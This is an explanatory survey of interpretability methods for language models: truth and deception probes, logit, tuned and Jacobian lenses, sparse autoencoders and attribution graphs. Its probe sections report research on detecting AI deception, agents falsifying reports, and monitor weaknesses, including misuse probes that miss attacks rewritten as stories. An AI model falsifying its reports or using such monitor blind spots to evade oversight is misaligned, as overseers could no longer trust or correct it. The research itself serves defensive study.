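The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second penalizes assigning 0.5 to both every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This search averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not reduce the accuracy of the search. This was the most promising result, because it suggested that a probe could recover knowledge the model was not expressing.

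*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that the formula is not specific to truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The search could therefore return a probe for whichever such property stands out most.

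In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a search for the model's knowledge often found another prominent feature instead. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many runs of the search then found a direction for the added word, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. When the prompt included a more realistic distraction, the opinion of a character called Alice, the search found Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises the activations within clusters before the search to make such features less prominent. This may remove a known distraction, but it can't guarantee that the next most prominent feature is the model's knowledge.

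### How well truth and deception probes generalise

Labels remove that ambiguity, but a probe trained on labelled examples can still learn something that only correlates with truth in those examples. Findings since 2025 are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently across a statement and its negation.

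Poulis and colleagues found that probe performance depends heavily on the layer. In the model they studied most closely, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On sentences with "not", however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This would happen if the probes had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, a truth direction appeared only in later layers, and probes transferred less well as statements required more steps to check.

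Deception probes have a similar problem with their training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Google's Gemma 3 models to answer honestly or to give false answers, and trained probes to distinguish the two. The best probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model size. But in 29% to 41% of the cases where the model was told to answer falsely, it gave the correct answer anyway, and the two probes Kumar checked scored these cases just as high as those where it gave a false answer. The probes may have detected an intention to deceive, as Kumar notes, or just the instruction to answer falsely.

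The scores were much lower on other kinds of deception. With the largest model, the probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on cases where the answer contradicted the model's apparent belief. Changing the model's style, such as having it talk like a pirate, could also reduce probes for this model to chance. This weakness was easier to fix, as training on four extra styles gave the probe an average AUROC of 0.98 on four others that were not in its training data.

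*Rift* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, but on less evidence. A probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. However, each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies may have shared a recognisable template. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better between datasets if they use only the main directions along which a model's activations vary when it plays different roles.

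A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases at the low false-alarm rates a monitor would need. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to 1%. Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day on a service with 100,000 harmless turns a day. The probe read the activations of a different model that had been given the agents' transcripts, so the result doesn't show that the agents' own activations reveal deception.

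### Probes in deployed systems

A monitor only needs to predict the right label better than the alternatives do, so it matters less whether the network itself uses the information. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that for detecting hallucinations, a model's confidence in its output worked at least as well as a probe in every model with more than 410 million weights. A probe's main advantage for this task is that it can flag a hallucination before the model has written anything. The paper also found that steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested.

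Probes also need little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that now run in versions of Gemini available to users. These probes detect misuse in the prompt and don't measure whether the model is truthful.

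The simplest version averages a linear probe's score over all tokens. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of those in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes the signal in long prompts. If 50 tokens score 10 each and the rest score zero, the average is 0.5 over 1,000 tokens but 0.005 over 100,000. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over windows of ten tokens, weighting some tokens more than others, and took the highest result. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

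Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by passing the probe's least certain 8% of cases to a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a similar combination on Claude Sonnet 4 and reports that it helps partly because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the combination did. Deliberate evasion remains a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of them.

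## Reading activations as words from the model's vocabulary

A lens describes an activation in words from the model's vocabulary, so it isn't limited to one chosen concept as a probe is. It replaces the remaining layers with a fixed map, then applies the unembedding matrix to the result to find which words the activation would lead to. The three main lenses differ in the map they use.

### The logit lens

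The simplest lens uses no map at all. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) credits it to a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist and described it in 2020. The logit lens treats an activation h_ℓ from layer ℓ as if it were the last one:

scores = W_U · norm(h_ℓ),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step before the unembedding. The result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing to the residual stream.

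*J-Space* (2026) tries this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the earlier layers, the lens lists ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The model may well have identified the spider earlier, in a form this lens can't decode. Layers can change which direction in the residual stream represents a concept, so an early layer might represent "spider" along a direction that the unembedding matrix associates with a different token.

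### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. It has a separate matrix A_ℓ and a constant list of numbers b_ℓ for each layer:

scores = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the scores match the model's final output as closely as possible.

This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output, but it can hide intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared it with other lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt leads to the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while "Mars" appeared only further down the list. The researchers suggest that the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be, then lists the most likely words of that kind.

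In the first third of the model, the fitted matrix had almost no effect. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the activation.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in the same study, in July 2026. It measures what an activation causes instead of what tends to follow it. A very small change to an intermediate activation slightly changes the final activations at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in number i of the final activation per unit of change in number j of the intermediate one. The lens uses an average:

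J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The prompts resemble the text that models learn from in their main training.

Averaging over prompts separates the model's general disposition to say a word from its use of a concept in one context. Suppose that slightly strengthening a "France" direction raises the score of "Paris" by 0.9 on a prompt about capitals and by nothing on two other prompts, while raising the score of "France" by 0.4 on all three. "Paris" gains more on the first prompt, but "France" gains more on average, 0.4 compared with 0.3.

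To read an activation, the lens applies the averaged matrix before the unembedding:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, this method is the logit lens. A toy model with two numbers per activation shows how the two methods can differ. In the final layer, the first number stands for "spider" and the second for "legs", but an earlier layer stores them in the opposite order. The logit lens reads the earlier activation (0, 2) as "legs". The correct J_ℓ swaps the two numbers, giving (2, 0), which reads as "spider".

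Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why the Jacobian should work better than a fitted map in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. A map fitted to the final layer also picks up whatever the model usually computes later from a concept. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which leaves little room for such further processing. A fitted map can also rely on coincidences in the data. If two numbers x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and later layers compute 2x₂, a fitted map can use 2x₁ just as well. The Jacobian gives x₁ no weight, because changing x₁ alone has no effect.

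On the Gemma prompt, the Jacobian lens lists "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens shows it at all. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the activation at "ook", a token inside "crookedly". With increasing depth, the leading words went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then to "seven", though the model never wrote either number. In the final layers, the leading word was "edly", the next token of the sentence. Over many similar trials, mentioning the target in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the readout is better evidence of a silent calculation than of the model's control over it.

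### The J-space

Each token has its own lens vector, which is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Apart from rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of this vector with the activation. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of lens vectors can typically reproduce any activation, including one that has nothing to do with words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative weights:

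h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually no more than 25.

The J-space is the set of points that such sums can reach exactly. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to the activation, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

For example, suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each point in the J-space may use only one of them. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. Its nearest point to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The squared length of the activation is 10, and the J-space component accounts for 9 of it. The J-space is not a vector space, because the sum of two of its points can lie outside it. Here (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the J-space, but their sum, (1, 1), is not.

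To estimate how many vectors are active, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding them until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25. With that many vectors, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. This share doesn't measure how important the component is to the output.

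Twenty-five active vectors can also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the top 25 tokens at any comma, even counting every layer in the middle range. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 appeared among these tokens after it had read only the first few. The model had probably represented the category, which the lens could show only as individual animal names.

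### Swapping two concepts

Lens vectors can also be used to edit an activation. Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two concepts in three steps:

1. Find the coordinates c of the activation h along the two lens vectors. If V is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
2. Exchange the two coordinates to get c′.
3. Replace the activation with h + V(c′ − c).

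With lens vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 0.5, 2) has coordinates 3 and 0.5. Swapping these coordinates adds (−2.5, 2.5, 0) to the activation, giving (0.5, 3, 2). The third number stays the same because both lens vectors are zero in that position.

The method needs the pseudoinverse because real lens vectors are rarely at right angles. If the second vector were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot products with the activation would be 3 and 2.2, which would count the overlap between the vectors twice. The pseudoinverse gives 2.625 and 0.625, the amounts of the two vectors that add up to the activation (3, 0.5, 0).

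On a prompt asking how many legs the web-spinning animal has, replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. This is evidence that the model used "spider" to reach its answer.

### Comparing the lenses

The Mars prompt shows typical differences between the lenses:

| Lens | Map before the unembedding | Source of the map | Top words with increasing depth |
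|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | None needed | Fragments such as "vah" up to about layer 58, then "Mars", "red" |
| Tuned | A matrix and a constant | Fit to the model's final output | "red" from layer 38 |
| Jacobian | The averaged Jacobian | Effects of small changes, averaged over 1,000 prompts | "color", "Mars", "red" |

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they knew an intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor the model's next token. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice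 as much as ablating those of the other lenses, and swaps along its directions redirected the answer more often.

These tests look for unspoken intermediate words, which the Jacobian lens is meant to find. The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the last few layers all three lenses agree, because little computation remains for a map to replace.

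Part of the advantage comes from looking further ahead. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well come up a little later. Nanda's commentary notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to one position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens still favours words the model is likely to use soon. The effects of a small change are concentrated at relatively few positions, so averaging over every position adds noise. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects improved the lens significantly.

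### Results on open models

Nanda and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the findings on multilingual prompts and typos, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a less capable model. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related.

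They used only 25 prompts, which limits the computation needed. For each prompt, computing a Jacobian takes one backward pass (a calculation of effects from the output back to earlier layers) per number in the activation. With 5,120 numbers, 25 prompts need 128,000 passes and 1,000 prompts need over five million. On Claude, a lens made from 10 prompts already outperformed the other two lenses.

*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The scores seem to measure how well each lens predicts upcoming tokens, and the Jacobian lens did badly at this on Claude too, so the GPT-2 and Claude results may not conflict. The post also reports that a constant in the final step of both lenses correlates with how common each token is (r = 0.66), so frequent words can rank highly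 whatever the activation contains. Removing the constant changed the rankings drastically, but the Jacobian lens still scored worse.

*Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announces ready-made lenses for 12 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. These should make further comparisons easier. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes the standard lens and a variant that uses different rules for the backward pass, for Qwen and Gemma models.

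### Limits of the word lists

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do and the averaged Jacobian fails to capture it because the layers are so far from the output. In Qwen, the boundaries between groups of layers were less clear than in Claude.

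The lens replaces many nonlinear layers with one linear map, which can hide effects that depend on a threshold. Suppose a later neuron outputs 0 until its input x exceeds 2, then outputs x − 2. If x exceeds 2 in only 5% of contexts, the average effect of a small change in x is 0.05 per unit, although the effect is 1 per unit whenever the neuron is active. Nanda expects such errors to cause more trouble for interventions than for readouts, because steering along an inaccurate vector also adds the inaccurate part. He would use the lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour and expects many false positives.

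Some word lists make no sense even in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. A list that makes sense can still be ambiguous. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a calculation about one spider or from a sentence about eight spiders.

The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token, so what it finds depends on the model's vocabulary. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Nanda and his colleagues found that the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as lines of verse that at first look like prose. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. This result is preliminary, and an English vocabulary might have no single token that could reveal the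 same thing.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this limit with a template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it, and the researchers average the model's activations just before the word would appear. They then make the word's template by adjusting this average to bring out how it differs from other words' averages. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of the two names did not. On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for hidden words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and each takes a few hundred runs of the model. The template lens also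 sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, probably because both learn from what the model is about to output.

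## Breaking activations into labelled features

A lens can describe an activation only with words that are in the model's vocabulary or that someone has chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own list of many thousands of directions from the activations, and people or other models name them afterwards. The SAE is a separate, fairly simple network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of these directions.

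*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply the method to language models. The work was intended as a step towards a complete, understandable list of a model's features, which might let people guarantee that the model won't do anything dangerous, such as deceive them. Researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but have found it hard to show that the directions SAEs identify are the models' own features.

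### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is the activity of one latent, the SAE's learned counterpart of a feature. Each latent also has a direction d, which is its column of W_dec, so the approximation is

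ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a wide SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly with thousands of latents active at once, which is too many for a person to interpret.

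The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate a feature's strength. If a single latent accounts for an activation of length 2, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz. With λ = 0.2, this is lowest at z = 1.9 instead of 2. The SAE could also reduce the penalty by making z smaller and d longer, so designers often fix every d at length one, as in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). A popular alternative called TopK drops the penalty, keeps the K most active latents, and sets the rest to zero.

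Anyone training an SAE has to choose its width (the number of latents), its sparsity (how many are active at a time) and the layer to train it on. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical set-up in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, where each activation has 2,304 numbers. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation, with between 80 and 320 active per token. Training one took about 12 hours on a single GPU and used 500 million tokens of text. An SAE trained on one layer generally doesn't work on another, because the same concept may lie along a different direction there.

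### Three features in two dimensions

SAEs are meant to undo superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along directions of length one that are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The simplest encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

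| Active features | Activation | Dot products | Encoder's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, strength 2 each | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |

The encoder outputs the correct value when only one feature is active. When two are active, each lowers the other's value by 2 × 0.5, so the encoder outputs 1 for both instead of 2. The decoder then returns (0.5, 0.87), which is half of the activation.

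To correct this interference, training has to give the encoder different weights from the decoder. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the readings for the pair, but a feature on its own would then read as 4. No choice of weights and biases gives correct readings for every feature on its own and every pair. For latent 1 to read 2 whether or not feature 2 is present, its weights must have a dot product of zero with d₂, and the same applies to feature 3 and d₃. In two dimensions, only zero weights meet both conditions, and a latent with zero weights gives the same reading for every activation.

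The SAE can reconstruct this pair perfectly with a fourth latent that has encoder weights −d₃, a bias of −1 and the direction d₁ + d₂. The new latent reads 1 when features 1 and 2 occur together and 0 for every other pair or single feature. With the original latents' readings of 1 and 1, the reconstruction is exactly 2d₁ + 2d₂. But the new latent represents a combination that the network never stored as a separate feature, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that each latent matches one feature.

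Directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually overlap much less than this, but many more features are active at once.

### Writing and scoring labels

Training produces directions without names. *DECODE* (2026) puts the usual number of latents between 16,384 and 262,144, far too many to label by hand, so researchers normally use a language model. Korznikov and colleagues did this for 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE:

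1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Have GPT-4o mini write a short description of what they share, such as "math expressions".
3. Collect 100 test passages, 50 that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give a separate copy of GPT-4o mini only the description and the test passages, and have it predict which ones activate the latent.

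The label's score is the share of correct predictions. Guessing would give 0.5, and the labels for one standard type of SAE averaged 0.90.

A label can score well on this test and still be much too broad. Suppose a latent activates only on the word "pizza" and its label is "food". All 50 activating passages mention food, so the predictions based on the label are correct for all of them. If one of the 50 random passages also mentions food, the label scores 0.99, although the latent doesn't activate on soup, bread or other foods. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder test, using passages that don't activate the latent but do activate another latent with a similar direction.

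Labels based on the strongest examples have a related problem, because the latent may respond to something else when it activates more weakly. The strongest examples also can't show which passages should have activated the latent but didn't. Some recent methods therefore sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes inactive documents, and scores a label by how well a model can use it to rank documents by activation strength.

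A label can predict perfectly when a latent is active without describing the latent's effect on the output. For example, a latent could activate on questions about dangerous chemicals and make the model more likely to apologise. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote separate descriptions of the inputs that activate a latent and of the effect of changing it. Where both descriptions were reliable, they differed in meaning for 70.7% of latents, so a label written from inputs alone is a poor guide to steering.

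### Splitting and absorption

The list of latents also depends on the width of the SAE. A single latent for mathematics in a narrow SAE may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a wider one. This is called feature splitting, and it can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L", a split that is easy to understand. *DECODE* describes a less helpful kind, in which two latents might respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms with no discernible difference between them.

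Chanin and colleagues discovered a more serious problem, feature absorption, in which a latent that seems to track a general concept fails to activate on certain examples of it. They studied whether SAE latents could identify a token's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", which activated latent 1085 instead.

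The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The token "short" produces the activation s + t. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs this with an activity of 1 on each latent, for a total of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along s + t, it can reconstruct the activation alone with an activity of √2, about 1.41. The "S" latent then has to stay at zero, or s would be counted twice. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty is lower with absorption.

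Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific feature was present.

They also checked that latent 1085 carried information about the first letter. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared once they removed from latent 1085 the direction that a linear probe used to recognise tokens starting with "S".

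Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds released by Google DeepMind. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but no choice of width or sparsity removed it. The measure counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly activates in its place, so the true rate is probably higher. No SAE's latents recognised first letters as well as the linear probe did. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes an SAE that learns hierarchies of features, the kind of structure that causes absorption.

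Someone who read only the strongest examples for latent 6510 would have no reason to doubt the label "starts with S". For a latent labelled "deception", the cases missing from its strongest examples could be the ones that matter.

### Readable features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels with high scores show that an SAE has found what a network learned. If so, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should get low scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the models with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE.

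The labels for random networks often scored about as well as those for trained ones, particularly in the larger models. Scores fell close to chance in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it occurred.

A network with random weights still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, and an SAE can find that regularity. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent's strongest examples were about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes, and all three contained the word "trainers". The label began "Nouns denoting people who train others", which sounds like a concept, but the latent had apparently picked out the word regardless of its meaning.

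Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In trained models this number grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts, while latents in random networks still activated on only one or a few tokens. So SAEs may well extract more from a trained network than from a random one, even though the average label score doesn't reflect it.

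Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead. Their main comparison was:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy when detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

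In the baseline that did best overall, each direction started at random but could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has almost no overlap with a given feature, but a turn of that size can raise their cosine similarity to about 0.6, so this SAE could still learn a lot. When the directions could not move at all, the explained variance was 0.58 and the score for changing facts was between 0.57 and 0.62, both clearly worse than for a fully trained SAE. But in concept detection, the fixed random directions reached 0.70 at one sparsity setting, the same as a fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

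Researchers can't check whether an SAE has found a real model's features, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right width and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the TopK type recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

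The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. Even so, the results weaken the hope of a complete list of features, which matters because a dangerous behaviour could easily depend on a rare one.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

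An SAE can be useful without recovering the model's own features. In 2025, several groups tested whether SAEs outperform simpler methods in practice.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They used 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tested conditions where a ready-made list of concepts might be expected to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. The SAE classifiers did not consistently beat those trained on activations in any of these conditions. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until compared with a strong enough alternative.

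Wu and colleagues ran a second comparison, using 500 concepts and Gemma 2 2B. Four methods detected the concepts better than an SAE, including a simple linear probe and asking a language model. Prompting and further training also steered the model better than changing an SAE latent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. They gave this as one reason for making basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

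Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. In every case, the researcher names a concept and then detects it or steers towards it. An SAE cannot add information to the activation it reconstructs, so a probe trained on the activation has access to at least as much information. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researcher couldn't have named in advance.

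In a study of which news headlines get more clicks, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and labelled only those. They treated the labels as hypotheses, for example that headlines with a certain theme attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives tested, which included asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

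Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly, which reveals any relevant headlines the latent missed. This deals well with absorption, but it can't recover concepts the SAE never finds. The headline study's findings were also about patterns in text, which are easier to verify than claims about what a language model computes.

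In 2026 the distinction between detection and discovery still fits the evidence fairly well. There is little reason to replace a linear probe with an SAE just to detect a known concept more accurately, but SAEs can be worth using for detection when people need to see the reasons for a decision. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, describes each latent in at most 20 words so that a person can see what the detector responds to. SAEs remain an active research subject, and researchers have also used them in auditing tests.

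### Transcoders

An SAE shows which latents are active at one layer but not how they arose or what they lead to. For this, researchers use a transcoder. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an SAE learns to reconstruct an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does to it. Its formula has the same form as an SAE's,

ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec,

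but training compares ŷ with the MLP's output for the input h instead of with h itself. The sparsity requirement remains. Each latent therefore has a condition under which it becomes active, given by its encoder weights, and an effect on the residual stream, given by its decoder direction. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can add to the output of several later ones.

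Once transcoders replace all the MLPs, latents in one layer connect to latents in later layers through simple sums. Researchers can then trace a path from the input to the output.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of these connections for one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build one:

1. Replace each MLP with its transcoder.
2. At each layer and position, add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. This error term makes the new network behave exactly like the original, but only on this prompt.
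3. Create a node for each input token, active latent, error term and output token of interest.
4. Calculate how much each node directly contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

For step 4, the attention patterns stay fixed at their values for the prompt. The contribution of latent s to latent t is then

z_s × (e_t · J d_s),

where z_s is the activity of s, d_s its decoder direction and e_t the encoder weights of t. J is the Jacobian from the earlier layer to the later one, which is the identity matrix if nothing in between alters the direction. With z_s = 3, d_s = (0.6, 0.8) and e_t = (0.5, 0.25), the dot product is 0.5 and the contribution is 1.5.

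One of the best-known graphs concerns a rhyme by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Peng and colleagues recount what Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found at the end of the first line. A latent for words that rhyme with "it" was already active there, along with one for "rabbit". In simplified form, the graph is:

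"grab it" → words rhyming with "it" → "rabbit" → second line ends in "rabbit"

This suggests that the model had chosen the rhyme before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues supported this interpretation with interventions, which were needed because a graph of the replacement network is only a hypothesis about the original network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a different method and found signs of the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6.

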